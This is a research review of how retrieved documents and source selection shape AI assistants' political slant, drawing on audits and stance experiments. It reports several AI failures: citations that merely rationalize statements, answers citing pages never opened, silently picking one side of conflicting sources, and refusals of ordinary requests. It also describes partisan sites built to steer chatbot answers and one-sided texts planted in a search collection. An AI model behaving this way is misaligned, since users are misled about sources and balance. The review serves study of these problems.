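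Zhao and colleagues used these predictions to choose relevant documents that would keep the answers' predicted leaning within a limit. This substantially reduced the leaning of the answers in most settings. The method requires a collection of documents already sorted by political side, and the open web isn't sorted that way. It also requires a target for the balance of answers. Zhao and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of liberal and conservative choices because they had designed the questions so that both options were equally plausible, and they say this is not a general rule.

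In both experiments, models chose between two prepared answers, so the corrections may not have changed any model's vocabulary. Commercial assistants rank pages by more than vector similarity, so a lean in GTE-base is not evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini leans the same way.

### Partisan sites that pose as local news

Someone who wants to influence an assistant's answers can publish pages for it to retrieve. Before the 2026 midterms, political groups ran websites that looked like local newspapers. In Alaska, The Alaska Independent belonged to American Independent Media, a left-leaning network, and The Alaska Navigator belonged to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group.

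NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning partisan news sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

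ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2 percent each), Claude (50), Gemini (41.7), Meta AI (37.5) and Grok (29.2). These percentages correspond to only 24 answers per chatbot, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, roughly 51 to 85 percent for ChatGPT and 15 to 49 percent for Grok. The difference between those two is probably real, but the order of the chatbots in between could easily be due to chance. Because NewsGuard's questions involved particular sites, the overall figure does not estimate how often chatbots cite partisan sites when voters ask about elections in general.

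Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so the chatbots could have cited more left-leaning pages only because more were available.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells subscribers a tool that displays its reliability scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In June 2026, it also launched its own chatbot, which costs $6 a month and answers only from 12,000 publishers that its staff have approved (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard therefore competes with the products it audits. These interests are a reason to have someone independent repeat the audit, though anyone can check whether a given answer cited a given site.

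Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) recounts that NPR, the American public radio network, found a similar problem in October. NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. In 19 of its responses, about half, ChatGPT cited a network of sites that mostly promoted Democrats. Gemini cited none of them, although it declined to answer seven times. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, but registration records showed that all 37 dated from 15 September. The sites were built for chatbots to read. They explicitly allowed AI crawlers and published many articles as questions and answers, and each offered a plain-text list of its pages.

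When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT's statement might have been accurate, since a site devoted to one candidate will supply more detail about that candidate than ordinary newspapers supply about a rival, but the choice of documents would still have slanted the answer.

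NPR asked most questions only once, but it repeated one query five times after OpenAI responded to its findings. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but described McCann's plan as the most detailed in only some of the answers. Answers with the same citation can therefore differ in wording, so counting citations is not a substitute for comparing the text.

Google may have excluded the network when it ranked search results rather than when Gemini wrote its answers. In early October, at least one of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and acted on it, and that its AI features build on its search rankings. By the time of NPR's test, the sites were missing from both Google's first page and Gemini's citations.

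Source choice can also change quickly. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, cites *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots used the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

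### Why an outlet's rating is a poor guide to an article

Many researchers estimate the slant of an assistant's sources by looking up a rating for each outlet, but such a rating may describe the outlet's audience rather than its text. The scores Yang used depend entirely on who shares a site's links, and every page on the site gets the same score. Yet a conservative outlet may carry a news agency's report that says "estate tax" throughout, and a centrist newspaper may print a guest column that says "death tax". Yahoo, the outlet Claude used most in the Senate study, republishes articles from many other publishers, so its single score covers all of their styles.

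An outlet's average slant, even when accurate, can be a poor guide to the slant of a single article. As an invented example, say one outlet's articles average 0.45 and another's average 0.55, and each outlet's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. A random article from the more liberal outlet will then be more conservative than a random article from the other about 32 percent of the time.

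These differences would average out over many answers if assistants picked articles at random, but a search picks the articles that best match a query. A search for "death tax repeal" could return the few pieces in a liberal newspaper that use the term, perhaps because they quote or argue against it. The outlet's average slant would then repeatedly misstate the slant of the retrieved articles in the same direction.

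Ratings also leave out much of what assistants read. In Yang's data, 91 percent of citations went to sites other than news outlets. New sites have no history to rate, and the Kalamazoo Beacon was about five weeks old when NPR ran its test. An owner's politics don't establish a site's slant either. Werdmuller calls the Ballot Brief's creator right-wing, but determining whether the site's pages favour Republicans requires reading them.

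A source can also be neutral in one respect and slanted in another. In autumn 2024, Google had the most neutral sources of the three search engines that Poudel and Weninger compared, but in the audit by Damião and colleagues it had the strongest tilt towards issues that matter to Republicans. The two studies used different queries and different parts of Google, so they may not conflict. But a researcher with only the outlet ratings would have missed the tilt in subjects. To measure the slant of a retrieved article, the researcher has to save and score its text.

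### A citation does not show that the model read the page

Saving the full page can still give the wrong text, because the model may have read only the snippet that the search engine displayed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, searched, it answered without opening any page 53.6 percent of the time. In one case it received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, citing the company's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

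Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open models identical stored search results. The share of searches in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6 to 76 percent. Luna's share dropped to 9.9 percent, so this behaviour depends on the search tool as well as the model. Answers written from snippets alone were outdated 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. Snippet-only answers were also more likely to cite a page that contradicted them.

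The study tested facts, but a measurement of slant would also be distorted if the model read only snippets. Suppose an article uses "death tax" in its headline and "estate tax" 20 times in its text. A phrase count of the whole page would class the source as using mostly the Democratic term, though the model might have seen only the Republican one. If the article's last paragraph explains that small estates owe nothing, a comparison of claims would record that the model dropped the exemption, even if that paragraph never reached its input.

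Citations can mislead even when the model received the cited pages. Walters and colleagues cite an experiment by Wallat and colleagues that used one open model and altered documents. Up to 57 percent of the citations were rationalizations after the fact, meaning that the cited document had not produced the statement. An assistant can also take a phrase from one page and cite another. To trace a phrase, a researcher needs a log of the exact text that entered the model's input, including pages that the answer does not cite.

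Putting a document directly into the prompt avoids this uncertainty but can change how much the model uses the document. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim about sport in 14 of 50 cases when Walters and colleagues left it to find the right page among search results, and in none when they put the same page in its prompt. A source swap that supplies whole articles may therefore show more inheritance than live search would, since in live search the model might never open them.

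## Do answers take on the wording and stance of slanted documents?

A retrieved document can influence an answer's position, its vocabulary or both. Researchers have measured position more often, because a model's choice between two sides is easy to record. The main evidence on vocabulary comes from Salari and colleagues' March 2026 study of COVID-19 research and a follow-up in July.

### Finding patterns of language in COVID-19 articles

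The researchers collected about 1,100 academic articles from 2020 to 2022. A small group of them promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and the antibiotic azithromycin. The much larger group followed international health and science standards. To find the patterns of language in these "controversial" and "endorsed" articles, the researchers used Lexical Multidimensional Analysis, a method that looks for words that tend to appear in the same texts. It has five steps:

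1. Compare the two groups of articles and keep the words that one group uses significantly more than the other. This gave 1,345 keywords for the endorsed articles and 553 for the controversial ones.
2. Find the words that tend to occur within four words of a keyword, such as "mechanical" near "ventilation". Keep the 500 most strongly associated pairs from each group, so that the larger group does not dominate.
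3. Record which of these 1,000 pairs each article contains, and calculate how strongly the presence of each pair correlates with the presence of every other.
4. Run a factor analysis, which reduces many correlated measurements to a few underlying dimensions. Each dimension has a positive and a negative pole, and articles that contain the pairs from one pole usually lack those from the other.
5. Score every article on each dimension. An expert then reads the articles with extreme scores and writes a label and description for each pole.

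The analysis produced five dimensions, and the researchers kept the three whose poles best matched the two groups of articles. They took the five articles with the most extreme scores from each pole, 30 in all.

The two poles of a dimension can differ in subject as well as opinion. The positive pole of the first dimension has word pairs such as "hospitalized" with "patients", and the expert's label describes articles that endorse disputed drugs. The negative pole has pairs such as "social" with "media" and "anxiety" with "depression", and its articles are about the pandemic's effects on mental health. Salari and colleagues say that opposite poles are not necessarily opposite ideologies.

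### Similarity with and without documents

The researchers wrote two questions on each of 18 topics and assigned each question to one pole. For example, they assigned "Is hydroxychloroquine effective when combined with azithromycin?" to the disputed treatments pole and "How can I cope with anxiety and stress?" to the mental health pole. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B answered each question five times without documents and five times with the three most relevant passages from the articles for that question's pole.

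For each model and pole, the researchers joined all the answers into one text and compared it with the pole's articles. They measured semantic similarity by comparing vectors that represent the texts' meaning, and lexical similarity by comparing how often each word appears. Both measures have a maximum of 1. The table gives the averages for the four models.

| What the pole's articles do | Semantic, without → with documents | Lexical, without → with documents |
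|---|---|---|
| 1+: endorse disputed drugs | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.72 |
| 1−: examine mental health | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.74 |
| 2+: follow research ethics standards | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| 2−: compare treatments and favour disputed drugs | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| 3+: use statistics to favour disputed drugs | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.82 |
| 3−: encourage data sharing and discussion | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

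With documents, similarity rose clearly at four poles and hardly changed at the other two, research ethics and data sharing. The research ethics pole includes "translation" with "omissions", "reliability" with "warrant" and "peer" with "provenance", which read like a publisher's legal notices. The data sharing pole includes "online" with "supplementary" and "declarations" with "ethics". Similarity probably hardly changed at these poles because answering a patient's question doesn't require such language, whatever the sources say about treatment.

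The paper's text and its table of significance tests are inconsistent. According to the text, documents significantly affected semantic similarity only with a special prompt (described below), but affected lexical similarity with both prompts. In the table, the effect on semantic similarity is significant with both prompts, and the effect on lexical similarity only with the special one. The table also lists a p-value of 0.043 as not significant, although it is below the 0.05 threshold.

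The direction of the change is clear despite this confusion. Similarity rose in 41 of 48 comparisons and fell in five, counting each model, pole and measure separately. But the four models answered the same questions from the same articles, so the comparisons are far from independent.

### Does greater similarity mean inherited slant?

An answer can become more similar to an article by covering the same material. Semantic similarity rose most at the mental health pole, where there is little ideology for an answer to adopt. A model given text about online learning and anxiety will mention both more often, so its answer will score as more similar even if it takes no position.

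The instructions changed along with the documents. Without documents, the prompt told the model to use its prior knowledge. With them, it told the model to use only the retrieved text and ignore what it already knew. Some of the rise therefore comes from the models following instructions. The result is still relevant to systems that give such instructions, but an assistant that searches the web may be free to combine its sources with its own knowledge. The design of *RAG-Stress* (2026), a test of how far models rely on evidence, would separate the effect of the documents from that of the instructions. One version of its prompt tells the model to follow the documents even if they seem mistaken, and another tells it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts.

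The study also lacks a source swap, the comparison that would isolate the effect of slant. Models answered the hydroxychloroquine questions with articles favouring the drug but not with articles criticizing it. In the follow-up's list of questions, one question, on how doctors assess the risk of severe illness, appears at both poles of the third dimension. Comparing the two sets of answers would have made a small source swap, but the published scores pool that question with others.

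Another weakness of the lexical measure is that it applies TF-IDF to a collection of only two texts, the answers and the articles. TF-IDF normally reduces the influence of words found in most texts of a collection, but with only two texts it barely separates common words from distinctive ones. That may be why the research ethics pole had the highest lexical similarity in the table, 0.87, even when the models were given nothing to read.

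An example in the paper shows that similarity can diverge sharply from stance. The special prompt described a pole's ideology, listed its typical vocabulary and told the model to write accordingly. Given no documents, Gemini said under the ordinary prompt that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin was not considered an effective treatment, but under the special prompt it wrote that the combination had "shown promise" and could be effective. Yet its average semantic similarity to the articles endorsing disputed drugs was lower with the special prompt (0.75) than with the ordinary one (0.81), and its lexical similarity was also slightly lower. These averages cover several questions, so they do not describe that one answer, but a measure of inherited ideology should have risen when the model was told to adopt the ideology.

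The study therefore shows that documents shift these models' answers towards the documents' content. It gives much weaker evidence that the answers take on the documents' slant. All four models are also far less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

### Temperature and an instruction to stay neutral

In the July follow-up, Salari and colleagues repeated the experiment at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Answers written from documents were more similar to the reference articles at every temperature. Temperature had a statistically significant but small effect. With the special prompt and documents, average semantic similarity was less than 0.01 higher at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0.1, while the documents raised it by about 0.10. Lowering the temperature would therefore do little to keep a source's language out of an answer.

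One result looks like an error in the data. At a temperature of 0.3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen scored nearly the same with the ordinary prompt without documents as with the prompt that included them. Without documents, the similarity of Qwen's answers to the mental health articles was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.90 at 0.3 and 0.74 at 0.5. Some answers written from documents may have ended up in the wrong set, which is a more likely explanation than the researchers' suggestion that a little randomness temporarily improves alignment.

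The follow-up also tested an instruction to stay neutral, but only on GPT-4o-mini. The prompt included the same ideological description, vocabulary list and articles, but told the model to use them only to understand the question and to keep its answer "strictly neutral". Lexical similarity fell the most and semantic similarity the least.

This pattern suggests that a model can drop a source's vocabulary more easily than its content, but there are other explanations. The prompt listed the words to avoid, which makes avoiding them easier. A neutral answer to a question about hydroxychloroquine also still has to discuss hydroxychloroquine, so we should expect much of the semantic similarity to remain. The two measures use different scales, so a larger drop in one doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in the text. Salari and colleagues also call the prompt used for comparison "regular" in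 one place and "positive" in another. If it was the prompt that told the model to adopt the ideology, part of the drop came from removing that instruction.

### Arguments that change a model's stance

Studies of stance have stronger designs because they supply arguments for both sides of the same question. For their MILLSTONE test, Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against. The subjects range from gun control to whether golf is a sport. A language model reworded each question neutrally, and the models under test had to choose position A or B.

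The researchers tested each model with no arguments, with arguments from one side only, with three arguments from one side and one from the other, and with equal numbers from both sides. They randomized the order of the arguments, phrased every question in six ways and ran each version 15 times. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues. Four others, two from OpenAI and two from xAI, answered questions only on the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

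The score for an issue depends on how often a model changes sides and by how much:

score = 100 × Σ w·|p − p₀|·c / 9

Here p is the share of answers for the "pro" side with a given mix of arguments, and p₀ is the share without arguments. The weight w is 3 for a balanced mix, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 1 for a one-sided mix. The value of c is 1 if the majority of answers changed sides and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 9, the largest possible total, and multiplying by 100 puts the score between 0 and 100. Suppose 67 percent of answers are "pro" without arguments and 14 percent are "pro" with three "con" arguments and one "pro" argument. The majority has changed, so this mix adds 2 × 0.53, or 1.06, to the sum.

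The average scores on the full set look low, ranging from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten most divisive issues, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.6. But many changes don't affect the score. If a model goes from 95 percent "pro" to 55 percent, the shift adds nothing because the majority is still "pro".

Shifts on a single question can be very large. When asked whether historic statues should come down, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose each side half the time if it was given no arguments. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97 percent of answers when given only arguments against. When the arguments were split three to one, it sided with the majority in 93 percent of answers if most were for removal, but in only 59 percent if most were against.

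Many models had a firm position before they were given any arguments. In 39 percent of model-issue combinations, at least 95 percent of the answers without arguments took the same side. On 21 issues, all five fully tested models were almost unanimous. On such an issue, an answer may agree with its documents without being influenced by them, and documents on the other side may not change it. Even one-sided arguments failed to change each of the five models' stances on some issues.

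Claude Opus 4 also stopped refusing to answer once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. Without them, it refused 83 percent of the time on gun control, 74 percent on reparations for slavery and 38 percent on abortion. An assistant that declines to take sides when answering from memory might therefore take a side after a search.

MILLSTONE measures only which position a model chooses, not how it words the answer, and the prompts force a choice that models would avoid in many real answers. A change of position also does not always mean that the answer has taken on a document's slant, since a good argument is a legitimate reason to change position.

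### True documents that support one side

More recent models also follow one-sided documents. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked models 210 questions on 42 contested topics and varied the documents that a search could find. They added true but one-sided texts to the collection, all supporting a position in one version and all opposing it in another. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added texts and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 252 factually supported and clearly on the intended side.

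GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as for (1), neutral (0) or against (−1). Without the added texts, answers by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.04. When the added texts made up about 19 percent of the ProCon documents on a topic, the average was 0.37 in the "for" version and −0.33 in the "against" version. On average, fewer than two of the five documents the model received per question were added texts. When the added texts made up only 6 percent, the averages were 0.12 and −0.13.

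Comparing the two versions is close to a source swap for stance. The gap between them was 0.70 for Opus 4.8, about 0.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and 0.41 for Gemma 4 31B. As in the COVID-19 study, the models were told to use only the retrieved documents, so the gaps might be smaller in an assistant that can draw on its own knowledge.

Yang and colleagues then compared two remedies on Opus 4.8. The first was an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides equally and not to adopt either side's framing. With the largest number of added texts, it moved the averages only from 0.37 to 0.26 and from −0.33 to −0.29. For the second, a small classifier labelled each retrieved text, and the system gave the model two texts for the position, two against it and one neutral. This brought the averages to 0.15 and 0.04 on its own, and to 0.02 in both versions when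 combined with the instruction.

An instruction works poorly here because it cannot supply missing arguments. Choosing texts that differ in content was not enough either, because different texts can make different points for the same side. A standard method for avoiding repetitive results let through fewer of the added texts than the balancing method did, yet the answers in the "against" version still averaged −0.15.

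This result and the neutrality test on GPT-4o-mini suggest that telling a model to be neutral might make its answers sound neutral while leaving their content one-sided. This remains untested, because the two experiments used different models, subjects and prompts, and neither measured both wording and stance in the same answers.

### Does it matter who the source is?

A careful reader would give a campaign group's figure less weight than an independent statistic. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a particular answer, which was often wrong, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability, and the researchers combined existing ratings to measure reliability.

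A site's reliability barely affected how far the models changed their answers. The correlation was about 0.03 overall and no higher than 0.06 for any model. Given a more reliable and a less reliable site, a model changed its answer more for the reliable one about 51 or 52 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Popularity had slightly more influence, with a correlation of 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at resisting claims that would make their answers less accurate, but no better at distinguishing between sources.

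The models had some knowledge of which sites were reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate a site before answering again, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with established ratings. Rating the site first raised the correlation between its actual reliability and the change in the answer, but only to 0.09.

These questions were about numbers, and a reliable news site can still be slanted. But if models treat political claims the same way, naming a partisan source in the input will do little to reduce its influence. The age of a page may matter more. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) used artificial examples and found that models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. That would favour sites that publish heavily just before an election, like the ones ChatGPT cited in October.

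### When the documents disagree

When a search returns pages from both sides, the stance of the answer may differ from their average. In the MILLSTONE test, Llama 3.1 405B judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, negatively in every answer when it was given only arguments against the law. When one argument for the law was added, only 7 percent of the answers were negative, although most of the arguments still opposed it. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument shifted answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. A transfer ratio calculated from one-sided sources could therefore be a poor predictor of the stance of answers built on mixed ones.

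Researchers can check a model's stance on medical questions against the medical consensus. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models web pages that human assessors had judged helpful if the page agreed with the consensus and harmful if it didn't. On 27 general health questions, GPT-5 agreed with the consensus 82 percent of the time without a document, 99 percent with one helpful page and 43 percent with one harmful page. On 22 questions about COVID-19, a harmful page lowered its agreement only from 86 to 80 percent.

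The researchers suggest that developers had trained the models more carefully on COVID-19, where misinformation had attracted much attention. If so, models may resist slanted documents about COVID-19 more than those on other topics, which would make the pandemic a less suitable subject for studying inherited slant.

The user's phrasing added to the effect of the page. Given a harmful page on general health, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus 51 percent of the time when the question assumed the right answer and 33 percent of the time when the question assumed the wrong one.

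Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a helpful and a misleading document together. The order made little difference, unlike in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where two small open models relied most on the first documents. When ten passages were split eight to two, answers were almost always right if the eight were helpful, and much less often right if the eight were misleading. The majority passages always came first, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of their number from that of their position.

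A model may also present one side without mentioning that its sources disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which models had to find a name in texts that contained two contradictory answers. With texts of about 1,000 words, they almost always gave one answer and did not mention the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages explanation. But when the researchers removed that request in some of the tests, the models still did not mention most of the contradictions.

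An average stance score cannot detect whether an assistant picks a side without mentioning that its sources disagree. Suppose an assistant reads one article for repealing the estate tax and one against. If half its answers support repeal, half oppose it and none mentions the disagreement, they will average zero, the same as answers that all present both sides. Yang and colleagues obtained near-zero averages by balancing the documents, but some of those answers could still have taken one side without mentioning the disagreement. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) labels each answer separately, according to whether it picks one document without mentioning the conflict, mentions the conflict but leans one way, or mentions it and leaves it open.

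An average phrase score would hide the same difference if one article said "death tax" and the other "estate tax".

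## Do AI summaries of partisan news keep its slant?

Inherited slant is easiest to isolate when a model summarizes a single article. The user supplies the article, so the model doesn't write a search query or choose sources. A request such as "summarize this page" also contains no partisan terms for the model to repeat. Any slant in the summary therefore comes from the article or the model, and a researcher can compare the summary with the article.

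A user who asks for a summary of an article, rather than an answer about the estate tax itself, may want the summary to repeat the article's case for repeal.

### What three browsers did to political news

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary functions built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet on political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A script opened each page in each browser and requested a summary in a new conversation, producing 41,331 usable summaries of 13,777 articles. The researchers dropped Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently refused to summarize their pages.

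GPT-5.2 labelled the ideology of every article and summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). It was instructed to judge the author's framing, tone and evaluative language, and to ignore views that the author only quoted or described. It labelled 8,381 articles neutral, 2,919 left-leaning and 2,477 right-leaning. On average across the browsers, 28.3 percent of the left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of the right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, so most slanted articles showed no measured reduction.

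The researchers also report that summaries introduced slant in 2.6 percent of neutral articles, but that figure seems to be the average of the separate rates for left and right slant. Only 94.7 percent of neutral articles received neutral summaries, so the other 5.3 percent, or about one in 19, gained a slant of some kind.

The labels are coarse. Of the slanted articles, 96 percent had a label of −1 or 1, so their summaries normally counted as less slanted only if GPT-5.2 labeled them neutral. If a summary kept half of its article's slant, GPT-5.2 could have labeled it either neutral or as slanted as the article.

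Attribution may account for some of the measured softening. A summary that begins "The article argues that the death tax is ruining family farms" could count as neutral under GPT-5.2's instructions, because it only describes the author's view. But it keeps both the argument and the partisan phrase. Xia and colleagues did not count partisan phrases, so their results don't show how often this happened.

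### How much of the softening is labelling error?

If a judge labels texts inconsistently, articles can appear to lose slant when nothing has changed. In an invented example, 200 articles are clearly slanted, 600 are clearly neutral and 200 are borderline, and the judge calls a borderline article slanted half the time. It will label 300 articles slanted and 700 neutral. If it then labels exact copies of the same articles, 50 of the 300 slanted ones (17 percent) will seem to have become neutral, and 50 of the 700 neutral ones (7 percent) will seem to have become slanted. Losing slant looks more than twice as common as gaining it only because fewer articles were labeled slanted the first time.

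In that example, the total number of slanted labels stays at 300. Comparing totals is therefore a better test than comparing the two percentages, and the audit's published counts make this comparison possible.

| Texts | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Fall in slanted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | 18% |
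| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | 5% |

The average fall is about 20 percent, well below 30.8 percent. Edge clearly produced fewer slanted texts than it was given, but Comet produced only slightly fewer. Comet's summaries were less slanted than the original for 19 percent of right-leaning articles, but the number of right-leaning texts fell by only eight because nearly as many summaries of other articles were labeled right-leaning.

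Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found a similar balance in the tone of older models' summaries of news interviews. Between 7.3 and 8.6 percent of summaries changed the tone from neutral to negative, and at least 8.9 percent changed it from negative to neutral. The overall tone barely moved, although individual summaries often differed in tone from their source.

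The fall in totals is reliable only if GPT-5.2 detects slant as well in a short summary as in a full article. If it misses more in summaries, even the 20 percent fall is too high. To validate the labels, two people rated 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them on ideology 80 percent of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but the researchers don't report it separately for articles and summaries, and 25 articles would be too few to compare the two with any precision.

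Labelling error also seems to partly explain other results in the audit. Right-leaning articles received more neutral summaries 62 percent of the time when they came from left-leaning outlets, compared with 42 percent when they came from centrist outlets. The browsers may soften articles that go against the outlet's usual politics. But a right-leaning label is more likely to be a mistake on an article from MSNBC, a liberal channel, than on one from Reuters, and labelling the same material again would often correct it.

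Similarly, 9 percent of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, while only 1 percent received left-leaning ones. Some of these articles probably had a mild slant that GPT-5.2 missed.

The outlet's name is another possible cause, because it usually appears on the page the browser reads. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same articles under different outlets' names. All six of the main models they tested shifted their ratings of an article's politics towards the named outlet's reputation.

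Outlet names also affected summaries, though this evidence is weaker. For Mistral Small, adding an outlet's name changed the share of people and organizations described negatively by an average of 16 percentage points, counting increases and decreases alike. Two summaries of the same article will differ somewhat even under the same name, so the name's contribution is hard to determine without repeated summaries under one name.

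### Which party's articles do the browsers soften?

GPT-5.2 also labelled each text's stance towards the two parties as negative, neutral or positive. The table gives the share of partisan articles whose summaries were neutral, or at least more neutral than the article.

| Article's stance | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
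| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |

All three browsers softened praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them. To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries. They noticed that articles usually express praise through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which summaries easily lose. Criticism is more often the main content of the article, so summaries keep it. They also found that criticism of Democrats is often a secondary theme in articles praising Republicans, and short summaries tend to drop such themes.

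This explanation is plausible, but 20 articles are too few to establish it. If praise were simply easier to remove than criticism, the summaries should also have softened praise of Democrats more than criticism of them, but they softened both at almost the same rate. To support the point about secondary themes, the researchers report that 27 percent of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while only 14 percent of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic. But there were about twice as many anti-Republican articles, so both percentages correspond to a little under 600 articles.

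Labelling error could also produce part of the gap. When a label is rare, a larger share of the texts given that label are usually mislabelled, and those texts will seem to have been softened. Only 6 percent of the articles were labelled pro-Republican, compared with 31 percent labelled anti-Republican.

Chrome, Comet and Edge summarized the same articles, so Edge's different behaviour needs a separate explanation. Edge reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. As a result, left-leaning texts made up 54 percent of the slanted articles but 63 percent of Edge's slanted summaries, which shows that a browser can make partisan news milder and still shift the balance towards one party.

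Edge usually introduces its answer as a "clear, concise summary". It replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 3.5 percent of cases overall, but in 6.6 percent of cases for pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent for pro-Democratic ones. In one case, Comet wrote that an article "argues" that blaming Trump was misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses" whether he was responsible. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may neutralize pro-Republican articles more strongly than pro-Democratic ones.

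Swapping politicians' names within an article can separate a model's treatment of a party from differences in how articles are written. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden and found consistent differences in the summaries, including less emphasis on Trump in the same context. One weakness is that the swap can create statements a model recognizes as false, such as crediting Biden with one of Trump's policies. The summarizers they tested are also much older than those in the browsers.

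The browsers' results also varied by topic. Of the neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14 percent received left-leaning summaries and 3 percent received right-leaning ones. On immigration the figures were 10 and 2 percent. On Israel and the Middle East, the summaries softened 45 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones.

Xia and colleagues cite one other recent comparison of liberal and conservative outlets, by Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi. It tested chatbots with custom prompts and also found that summaries reduced ideological bias, with differences between the two groups of outlets.

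### Older models often added framing

Pastorino and Moosavi reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from small models such as BART to GPT-4 and Claude. They used the votes of three OpenAI models to decide whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the event through a particular interpretation. A summary could count as framed if it used evaluative wording, assigned blame or emphasised details selectively.

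To correct the jury's errors, an expert in framing labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert when unsure. Of the summaries the jury had called framed, the expert agreed on 77.8 percent. Of those the jury had called unframed, the expert judged 16.3 percent to be framed. If J is the share of a system's summaries that the jury calls framed, the calibrated rate is:

rate = 0.778·J + 0.163·(1 − J)

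A jury rate of 60 percent therefore becomes 0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163, or 53.2 percent. This is about the rate for human summaries of political news, which nearly all the larger models exceeded. On health and science, the human rate was 31 percent, and many of the larger models exceeded that too.

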